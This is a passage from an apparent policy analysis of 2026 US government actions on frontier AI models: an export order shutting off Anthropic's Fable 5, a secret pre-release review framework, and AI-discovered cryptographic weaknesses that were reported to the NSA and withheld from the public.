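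Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's national security division, was more sympathetic to the government when he wrote about the order three days later. He thought the government plausibly had the authority to issue it, and he considered the weights, the models' answers and access to the running models separately. The weights are the clearest case of controlled technology, but controlling them affects only the few people who handle them, such as foreign engineers at Anthropic. He thought it far from clear that using a model remotely is an export.

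He also suggests that a single answer could itself be "technology" if it contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. This reading avoids the problem of release, because the user certainly receives the answer, and it applies export law to what officials actually feared.

Suppose a programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to write a confidentiality clause, then asks for detailed help building a hacking tool that is on the export control list. The clause is not controlled, but the help with the tool, if the model gave it, might be an unlicensed export. On this theory, BIS could tell Anthropic to block that kind of help, which the safeguards were already meant to do. To justify blocking both answers, the government would need to show that the safeguards were inadequate, and the two sides disagreed about whether they were.

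The Harvard Law Review essay objects that Lutnick restricted the models by name, without mentioning individual answers or the controlled items they might help someone build. It adds that a ban on future answers restricts things that do not exist yet, which again looks like potential access. Rozenshtein's theory may therefore support a future order better than it defends this one.

### The lawsuit

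On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the US government. It had built its product on Anthropic's models, and its developers include Canadians who work from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. Anthropic was not a party to the case.

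Legion argued that no statute gave the government this power. It invoked the major questions doctrine, under which Congress must clearly authorise an agency to decide matters of great economic importance. According to Rasser, that doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February decision striking down the administration's emergency tariffs.

Legion also cited the Berman Amendment, which protects the flow of "informational materials" across borders. That amendment limits the president's emergency economic powers, not the 2018 export act that Lutnick cited, so it would have mattered mainly if the government had used the emergency powers instead.

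Legion dropped the suit once Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers at the firm, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI without warning, evidence or process. No court ruled on that question or on whether a reply to a prompt is an export. BIS could therefore send a similar letter to another company, and the next customer to sue would have to start again.

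### Sorting users by nationality

The stated concern was that people could use Fable 5 to attack computer systems. The order required no licence for Americans, though they could misuse the model as easily as foreigners could. It did require one for the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that had been testing the models and lost its access. According to Just Security, allied governments also lost a tool that many of them were using to find weaknesses in their own critical systems.

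The government described what Bostrom calls a development hazard, a danger that does not depend on who has the ability. Export controls are designed for enemy hazards, where the aim is to keep something from a particular rival, so the order would have made more sense if the government was mainly worried about China. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had got into Mythos and might copy it. But the report had a single source, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter.

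The shutdown addressed the government's fear of misuse only because Anthropic could not tell which users the order covered. If it had been able to check every user's citizenship and immigration status within the hour, it would have cut off the British testers and the Canadian programmers but left the models running for anyone in the United States with citizenship or a green card. The order would then have done less to prevent misuse.

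Barring Anthropic's foreign staff could have increased the danger, because some of them may have been best able to repair the safeguards. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that such a ban shuts out most engineers at American laboratories, since up to 70% of technical staff at the leading ones are foreign-born. This overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the rule does not count as foreign. But losing a smaller share of its engineers could still make it hard for a laboratory to fix a model.

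The second letter suited the problem better. By exempting the foreign employees of approved organisations, Lutnick accepted that a person's employer can matter more than their nationality. This arrangement resembled the permit for named recipients that Enemark had proposed after the H5N1 dispute. It works for a service because the provider can control each account.

### The best defence of the order

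Hoefer describes two ways a government can decide when to control a model. It can ask whether the model adds much to what adversaries can already do, or it can act whenever a model has a sensitive ability, regardless of what other models can do. Anthropic's defence relied on the first approach, because the company said rival models could find the same flaws. Supporters of the second approach can reply with the best argument for the order, which is that nobody can recall an ability once it has spread, and proof of a new danger may come too late.

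This argument is weaker for a hosted model than for open weights, because Anthropic turned Fable 5 off within hours. But it could not recall answers users had already received, or a copy of the model trained on those answers. If officials sincerely believed that attackers could get dangerous help that weekend, a temporary stop was reasonable. An export letter was also one of the few legal tools that could take effect the same day, and the department lifted the restriction in less than three weeks.

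That justifies a short emergency stop better than it justifies the way the government carried out this one. The government could have asked an outside body to check Amazon's finding, or published a summary of its reasons without explaining how to get around the safeguards. If Anthropic was right that other models had the same abilities, taking one of them offline protected few people. The government already had a centre that tested leading models under agreements with their developers, but no published standard linked the centre's findings to restrictions.

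The order also did damage abroad. The Chinese laboratory Z.ai released an open model the next day and promoted it as something any business could download and run itself. A leading Japanese laboratory advertised its own model as free from the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser regard these as responses to the order. Nobody trains a model overnight, so the order can explain the marketing better than the models' existence. Still, foreign buyers had just learned that they could lose access to an American model on a Friday evening.

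### The framework that the public cannot read

The export order also changed how companies saw the government's supposedly voluntary framework for testing models before release. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which called for the framework, expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Fortune (2026) reported that the executive order also let the government classify the process for deciding which models are covered, and gave that decision to the director of the National Security Agency.

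Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House then decided not to publish the framework, and only participating companies would receive the details. Stan noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

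Mitchell reported that the framework defines a covered model as a closed model with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". So a small company with a strong new model might not know whether the government expects to see it.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) lists the defendants as the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Legion's founder, Arthur Rothrock, gave a declaration in support, which links the case to the dispute over the June order.

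The government's first response was 132 pages of records, which revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October the National Cyber Director's office replied that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index that came with the refusal:

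| Records withheld | Pages | Main grounds given |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged government communications |
| A draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Privileged government communications |
| 28 messages to AI laboratories naming trusted partners | 46 | National security; the same 2015 law; confidential commercial information |

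The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information. The government wrote the framework, unlike Fable 5, so the framework easily meets one requirement for classification. It is harder to judge whether disclosure would do identifiable damage. The refusal letter refers to "grave damage", which is not one of the three levels in the 2009 order on classification (damage, serious damage and exceptionally grave damage). That may be careless drafting. The general definition that Mitchell's sources described would help an enemy very little, but the details of a hacking test might help a good deal.

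The messages about trusted partners combine two largely unrelated grounds for secrecy: commercial confidentiality, which typically covers customer lists, and national security. The government says it drew the names from confidential customer lists that companies submitted for national security purposes. If the names are classified, the laboratory staff who received them should have had security clearances, unless officials classified the names later.

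The privilege for internal deliberation protects advice that officials give before a decision, so it is a good reason to withhold a draft order. It is a weaker reason to withhold a framework that the White House describes as complete, although the same exemption also covers some communications with the president. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

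### Licensing under secret rules

Critics on the right and the left say the framework amounts to licensing. On 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the new system a "de facto involuntary" approval regime, citing the order against Fable 5 and the limits on GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the same argument and notes that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 broadly only after the administration approved it in July. It gives the hypothetical example of a president who lets the Republican Party use a new model before an election but withholds it from the Democrats. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but it would be difficult to detect without published rules.

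"Licensing" is legally too strong a word for the framework, because no statute requires a company to submit a model under it or punishes a company for refusing. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed such a duty without authority from Congress. But critics who call it licensing are largely right about how it works for the biggest companies, since they now know that if they decline a request, their model might be offline the same day and the government might not explain why.

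The system is also harder to challenge because it is voluntary. Courts could review a refusal under a formal licensing scheme, but a company that delays a launch "at the request" of officials has no refusal to contest. Its customers and competitors may never learn what the officials asked for.

It is reasonable to keep the government's hacking tests secret, since developers could train their models to pass published ones. That reason does not apply to the legal basis, the deadlines or the way to contest a decision.

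Rasser proposes that Congress create an independent review agency with a 30-day review before release and a 72-hour procedure for emergencies. The agency would have to put its findings in writing, and courts could review its orders. It might require only a repair and closer monitoring for a narrow weakness, and would reserve full suspension for acute threats. This range of responses would have suited the dispute over Fable 5, in which the government had few options between a private request and a worldwide shutdown. But Rasser would build the agency on the existing federal testing centre, which has only about 30 staff, and the companies whose models it would examine employ most of the people who know how to do the work.

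## Weaknesses in encryption found by AI in 2026

The June export order restricted two models because of what their users might do with them. By autumn, US officials were also worried about what AI companies' own researchers were finding with unreleased models, including weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption. Anthropic published attacks on encryption schemes in July and more on 30 November. But Anthropic and OpenAI had also each found weaknesses that they reported to the government and kept secret.

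Much of the internet's security depends on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line and lets people check who signed a message. It relies on mathematical problems that seem to take far too long to solve. For RSA, a system from the 1970s, the problem is factoring very large numbers, and for elliptic-curve cryptography it is working out how many steps somebody has taken around a curve. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems, so the US standards agency NIST has approved "post-quantum" replacements. The two main ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

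Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard. Cryptographers measure a scheme's strength in bits, and 128 bits means that the best known attack takes about 2^128 steps. A machine performing a trillion steps a second would take about ten billion billion years to run 2^128 steps, but only seven months to run 2^64. Cryptographers call a scheme "broken" if someone finds an attack that takes far fewer steps than the scheme's claimed strength implies, even if the attack is impractical.

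### The results that Anthropic published

On 28 July Anthropic published two attacks found by its model Claude Mythos. The first was on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. Green (2026) explained in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* that the attack roughly halves HAWK's strength in bits. Doubling the key sizes would restore that strength but make HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its appeal. The attack ran in a few hours against a weakened version that HAWK's designers had provided as a challenge. The second result improved on earlier attacks against a reduced version of AES, the standard method for encrypting data once two computers share a key. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and researchers often study versions with fewer rounds to learn how much safety margin the full one has.

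Publishing these results carried little risk. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the first attack had no targets, and the second did not threaten AES as people use it. Publication helped defenders considerably, because HAWK was fairly far along in the evaluation for a future standard and a flaw is much easier to deal with before a scheme is in millions of devices.

Green was most concerned that the HAWK attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. It combined well-known tools that human experts had failed to put together. Anyone with a sufficiently capable model may therefore be able to find other weaknesses.

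The second set of results, four papers on lattice cryptography, concerned the replacements themselves. Anthropic showed drafts to the US government. Knodel (2026) reports in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to* that it also showed them to several cryptographers in November. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new body of respected cryptographers, published its assessment of the work when Anthropic released the papers on 30 November. The group found no practical break of any standard in use.

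The main finding was a faster quantum method for certain structured lattices, the kind used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser wrote that using it against today's systems would take astronomical quantum computing resources (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). The method did not improve the known attacks that run on ordinary computers, and it did not affect unstructured lattices.

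A method can be faster in theory but useless in practice if its advantage appears only on very large problems. In an invented example, one attack takes 2^n steps for a key of size n, and a new one takes 2^(1000 + n/10). The new attack's step count grows much more slowly, but it is lower only when n exceeds about 1,111. At n = 200, the new attack takes 2^1020 steps, while the old one takes 2^200. The review group concluded similarly that the real attack would need more computation against ML-KEM and ML-DSA than known attacks.

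The papers still gave some reason for caution. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that Anthropic said it was now somewhat less confident in the mathematics behind the two standards over the long run. *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) recommended using several kinds of mathematics so that one discovery cannot undermine everything. Ben-Sasson helped develop a technology based on one of the alternatives, but the advice is standard.

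### The results that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models "in recent months" (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said that the findings were unrelated to the lattice papers, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public.

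The companies told the US government first, and said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, then briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). In a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had also been briefed.

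| | HAWK and reduced AES | Lattice papers | Withheld findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released? | Yes, on 28 July | Yes, on 30 November | No; the companies acknowledged them on 5 December |
| What does the attack affect? | A proposed scheme, and a weakened form of a standard | The mathematics behind the new standards | Some cryptography now in use on the internet |
| Could someone use it soon? | No | No, it needs a quantum computer far beyond any that exists | The companies and agencies say there is no immediate threat |
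| Who is known to have seen it before the public? | Anthropic | Several outside cryptographers and the US government | The US government, British officials and at least one other company |
| What can defenders do? | Drop or enlarge HAWK | Keep moving to the new standards, with alternatives ready | Move to the new standards sooner |

The difference in treatment makes sense if the companies' description is accurate. All three sets of results came from the same kind of work, but only the third gives an attacker a possible way into systems that people depend on now. Anthropic published the lattice papers while withholding the other findings, so it was not keeping all its cryptography work secret.

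### Why the withheld findings are an information hazard

These findings fit Bostrom's definition of an information hazard more closely than most of the AI research that laboratories have withheld. The information is true, and somebody who learned the method could use it to read private messages or forge signatures. Disclosure would harm the public rather than the company's market position. The misuse is also easier to predict than it was in 2019, when OpenAI had to guess how people might misuse GPT-2, because an intelligence service that had a way to read encrypted traffic would use it.

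The companies emphasised that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". By contrast, scientists created the airborne H5N1 viruses, so a funder could have prevented that particular danger by refusing the grant. If researchers refuse to look for a flaw in a curve, the flaw remains, somebody else may already know of it, and the curve's users will keep trusting it.

Two companies found the method separately within months, which is strong evidence that the discovery did not depend on one person's rare insight. However, they may have used similar models and techniques, so this does not show that a laboratory with much weaker models would succeed. The method is still worth protecting from criminals and smaller states. They fit Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" because they could use the method but probably could not discover it.

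In their terms, the case resembles a software flaw that is very slow to repair. The replacement exists, but organisations have to install it in browsers, bank systems, identity cards and devices that may be hard to update. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. An executive order earlier in 2026 brought the federal government's deadline forward from 2035 to 2030, according to Otto. Security researchers often wait about a month before publishing a software flaw, which would be far too short here.

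Replacing vulnerable encryption does not protect data that has already been intercepted. In its December press release, the NSA (2026) warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. If a hospital sends a patient's records over a vulnerable connection today and replaces its encryption next summer, keeping the attack secret protects those records only until someone who recorded the traffic learns how the attack works.

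### A warning without details

On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately, and described the discoveries, together with quantum computing, as a "significant threat". But in a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Neither statement named an affected algorithm.

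Both can be true. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, suggested that the joint statement was for the general public, and that an attack might be possible now but too expensive for all but a few organisations. Such an attack would matter a great deal to a defence ministry but very little to an online shopper. Readers had to work this out for themselves, and Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, noted that people had read the NSA's advice as meaning that all cryptography was broken, that everything was fine, or that it depended.

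NIST, which sets the civilian standards, might have cleared up the confusion, but it published only one statement (2026), late on 3 December. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the security researcher Christopher Soghoian complained that the statement contained no technical details and that NIST had not linked to it from its home page. He found the NSA the most useful source of technical information, even though many cryptographers distrust the agency.

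The NSA revealed more in a longer advisory than in its press release. It told operators to look for several algorithms, including elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521. It did not tell them to remove RSA, and it accepted RSA and P-384 as temporary measures for some purposes. Valsorda concluded the same day that the weakness probably affected 256-bit elliptic curves, including the widely used P-256 and Curve25519. He also inferred that the attack ran on ordinary computers, because AI companies had reported it and the agency had mentioned no advance in quantum hardware.

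This reasoning is plausible but not conclusive. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) collects the arguments on both sides. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi pointed out that the NSA had dropped P-256 from its own list a decade earlier, so leaving it out again was weak evidence of a new attack. On 3 December another cryptographer, Bruce Schneier, wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken in the cryptographer's sense. Google's Chrome team announced that from 15 March 2027 its browser would stop trusting P-256 keys held by the companies that vouch for websites' identities. By 5 December the rumours had gone from vague to specific, according to *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026).

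The warning was therefore something of an information hazard itself. In Bostrom's terms, the news that an attack exists is an idea hazard, and a list of algorithms to remove creates an attention hazard because attackers can learn from it where to look. An intelligence agency with its own mathematicians would have noticed the same omissions Valsorda did.

Defenders got conflicting advice. Prince told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Given what they knew, engineers could responsibly follow either him or the NSA. Following him would mean replacing RSA at once, while following the NSA might mean moving some systems to RSA until the new standards were ready.

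Investors also reacted without knowing the details. Most cryptocurrency wallets depend on elliptic curves, and bitcoin fell to a two-year low, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Prince*. Within hours of the warning, four bitcoin wallets inactive for nearly 17 years each moved 50 bitcoins to newer types of address, according to a CoinDesk report quoted by Tsai. The timing suggests that the owners moved them as a precaution, though they may have had other reasons.

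Other people filled the gap with theories. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspected that the NSA had known of the weakness for years and disclosed it only because AI could now find it. This theory is speculative and hard to reconcile with Whitehouse's statement that the discovery was new, though the NSA might have kept such knowledge even from its allies. Rumours had also surrounded the lattice papers, whose details became public within days. Knodel observed that the mere existence of the review group, created to give calm advice, had made people expect something terrible.

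Publishing a full account of the attack would probably have done more harm than the confusion did. But the government could have named the affected algorithms without explaining the method. Experts made a good guess within hours, so withholding the names did little to hinder a capable attacker, and it left ordinary engineers unsure what to replace first. Some doubt remained, so confirming the guess would have saved an attacker some effort, but someone willing to pay for an expensive attack can also pay to investigate two or three candidates.

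### What is known about the pauses and the proposed rules

The companies and agencies have confirmed on the record that the discoveries were made, that the companies reported them to the government, and that the companies decided to withhold the methods. Anthropic and OpenAI have also said they are strengthening safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

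Accounts of the government's wider role come mainly from anonymous sources. On 30 November The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematics that might break cryptography. The subjects included factoring, lattice problems and Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet", according to a passage quoted by int08h. The New York Times then reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such research at the NSA's request.

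On 6 December Reuters reported that Google's cryptography research had also come to a virtual standstill in November, citing two people familiar with the matter. One of them said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. Geo News carried the story as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

The same two people told Reuters that the NSA had shared proposed rules with AI companies. The agency was considering three measures:

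- requiring US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry
- giving the NSA a first look at any significant findings from AI code-breaking research
- limiting the ability of commercial customers to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or which agency would enforce them. The NSA, Google and Anthropic did not respond to its questions, and OpenAI pointed to the joint statement. On 7 December, Constantin (2026) noted in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* that The Next Web had not independently verified the report.

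Axios gave a similar account of the pause. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. The government then asked them to stop, partly because it feared that China might steal the work. It was unclear whether all of them stopped. VandeHei also described the NSA's checks on unreleased models as something like a "secret regulatory regime", which is consistent with the undisclosed review framework that officials completed in the summer.

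Several news organisations have reported the pause, so it probably happened in some form, although they may have talked to some of the same people. The evidence for the proposed rules is weaker because it comes from one report with two sources. The joint statement does not settle the matter. The companies wrote, in the present tense, that they "test" their models' cryptographic abilities, and they defended the practice without mentioning a pause.

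The best on-the-record evidence about the government's role comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He said on a podcast broadcast on 6 December that the government had "correctly" taken for itself the decision about "who sees what when". This does not confirm the three rules, but it suggests that officials have done more than give advice.

### Which law could support each rule

A clearance requirement makes sense only if there is classified information to protect. Officials can classify information about cryptology, and they could easily describe the damage that disclosure would do. But the companies found these weaknesses with their own staff and models, so the information does not belong to the government, which is an obstacle to classifying it. A company that tells the government about a discovery does not obviously give up control of its own copy.

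The government can classify its own analysis of the findings. It could also pay the companies to continue the research under contract and classify the results as information produced for the government. That would be the simplest lawful way to require clearances, but the companies would have to agree. Congress has not passed an equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act for mathematics that breaks codes.

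Export law could more easily support a restriction on foreign staff. Anthropic and OpenAI have probably lost the law's exemption for fundamental research because they withheld their methods after consulting the government. Explaining a method to a foreign colleague in San Francisco could require a licence if the method counts as technology needed to develop an item on the export control list, such as a code-breaking tool.

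That power belongs to the Commerce Department, however, and using it would not produce the NSA's rule, because an American engineer without a clearance could still see everything. A company could also end the control by publishing the method, since the exception that keeps some encryption software controlled after publication does not, on its face, cover a paper about an attack. The government would have to rely on the companies' restraint or persuade a court to block publication.

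None of the five grounds gives the NSA the right to see a private company's discovery first. The rules for dual-use research of concern come closest, because reviewers examine the work before the public sees it, but those rules cover life sciences and depend on federal funding. In the 1980s the NSA sought a standing committee to review academic cryptography papers before publication, according to int08h. A rule that let officials read a finding but not suppress it would be easier to defend in court, though the agency would still need a statute to compel a company that refused.

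Companies can voluntarily give the government a first look, as Anthropic and OpenAI effectively did in this case. Since the June export order, however, refusing would look risky.

Limits on customers need the least legal authority, because a company can decide what its own model will answer. A government order would be harder to justify. An order based on export law, perhaps on Rozenshtein's theory that some answers are themselves controlled technology, would not cover Americans. A rule covering everyone would probably need a new law.

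It would also be hard to write a filter for such a rule. Engineers look for weaknesses in algorithms to fix them, and students learn cryptography by attacking simple schemes. Boolean satisfiability has many uses outside cryptography, including checking chip designs. A company that blocked every subject on Chen's reported list would refuse to help with a lot of ordinary mathematics.

Trade secret law could help a company stop its own employees from disclosing the weaknesses it found, but it would not help Anthropic and OpenAI restrain each other, because each made its discoveries independently.

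### Foreign researchers and their own discoveries

One of Reuters' sources said that officials might classify the work of some non-American cryptographers in a way that bars the cryptographers from seeing it. This could happen at a company that employs foreign experts because American security clearances are mainly for American citizens.

In a hypothetical case, a Dutch cryptographer in an American company's Amsterdam office spends a month guiding a model towards an attack on a common signature scheme. The company reports the attack, and officials arrange a contract that lets them classify further work on it. The company then closes her account and collects her notes, but she still remembers the central idea. She cannot correct a mistake in the American team's next draft, although she may be the person best able to spot it.

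The legal status of what she remembers would be unclear. She has never held a clearance or signed an agreement with the US government, and her contract with the company might be the only thing that stopped her from talking. Export law would not help much either, because nobody can release to her what she already knows, though it could restrict new results sent to her from California. If she submitted a paper to an American journal and the European export control list covered its subject, the Dutch government might ask for an export licence, as it did with Fouchier's manuscript.

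Geo News reported that American companies would have to seek exemptions or keep the research for American staff. The list of trusted partners in the June dispute is a precedent for exemptions. A similar list would suit cryptography reasonably well, since there are few experts and the companies know them. But each foreign researcher would still need an official's permission to read their own results.

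An informal version of this system already seems to exist. Soghoian understands that the outside experts who know the details have promised secrecy and risk losing access if they speak. The threat of losing access works without any law, because few cryptographers would want to miss the most important event in their field. The promise of secrecy also stops the people best qualified to correct false rumours from doing so.

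### Would restrictions keep the knowledge from others?

Altman's argument is about who should decide. He called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and encryption something of a special case because the government's interest in it is so strong. The argument has some force, because a company can judge whether a proof is correct but does not know which foreign services are recording which traffic, or which military systems still use an old elliptic curve. Two companies deciding separately could also reach different answers, and the less cautious one would decide for everybody.

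Goldwasser partly agrees. She supports responsible disclosure and closer work between laboratories, security agencies and cryptographers, particularly when defenders need time, but she objects to slowing discovery itself. She argues that cryptography became strong through decades of open attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in people trusting cryptography, but many cryptographers without such an interest share her view on open testing.

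Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their joint statement, adding that American laboratories were not the only ones. OpenAI thereby endorsed the argument that slowing research would not stop adversaries. The same weekend, its chief executive said the government was right to make the decisions. The two positions are compatible, since a government can have the right to make a decision and still make it badly. Reuters took the passage as a hint of tension behind the scenes.

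Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and predicted that foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones.

Despite these figures, a Chinese laboratory might not have the withheld attack in 90 days, because a general lead in AI is not the same as a lead on one problem, and a laboratory has to choose to work on it. Still, it is useful to compare the estimate with the time that defenders need. Anthropic and OpenAI need about six months to protect their own systems, and the federal government has given itself until 2030. If secrecy lasts for only a few months, it will mostly help the organisations that move fastest.

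A few months could still be useful. Soghoian's argument applies most strongly to states with their own advanced AI companies, and less strongly to criminals, who would have to wait for a public model that could find the attack and would help them. This is a reason to withhold the method and place some limits on customers, but not to stop the research, because criminals learn nothing from work that a laboratory does in private and keeps secure.

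Even private research carries a real risk that a spy will steal the results, which gives officials a reason to stop it. VandeHei reported that this risk worried intelligence officials. But the weights of the models that found the weaknesses are at least as attractive to a thief, who could use them to find these flaws and others. A pause in research would leave the weights there to be stolen, while better security would protect both the weights and the findings.

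A pause also stops researchers from testing the replacements. Valsorda took some comfort from the lattice papers, because they suggested that the laboratories were examining ML-KEM and ML-DSA and had found nothing worse. The government is now telling everyone to adopt these two standards quickly. If researchers must avoid lattice problems, as Chen's reported instruction implies, they will not be using the best available tools to check the new standards while the world installs them.

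Giving the NSA a first look at weaknesses is more controversial than giving one to another agency would be, because of the NSA's history. It once put a backdoor into a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG (Cook, 2026, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*). Cryptographers also suspected it of putting one in the curves it supplied to NIST, until Claude's work in October largely cleared them. An agency that learns of a weakness before anyone else can warn the public or use it to listen in, and Soghoian said in effect that you never know whether the sword or the shield is giving the orders (龙, 2026, *美国国家安全局拟对AI密码学研究设限，谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic已暂停相关工作*).

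In December the NSA issued a public warning, sooner than the companies had expected according to VandeHei, and dropped its earlier objection to combining old and new methods so that organisations could switch faster. It may not act to protect the public next time, especially if nobody outside the agency can see what it has received. Companies could reduce that risk by reporting each finding to the NSA, NIST and CISA at the same time, with a fixed date by which the government must warn the public or explain to an independent reviewer why it has not. Codebreaking is not part of NIST's or CISA's work, so neither would have a reason to keep a weakness open.
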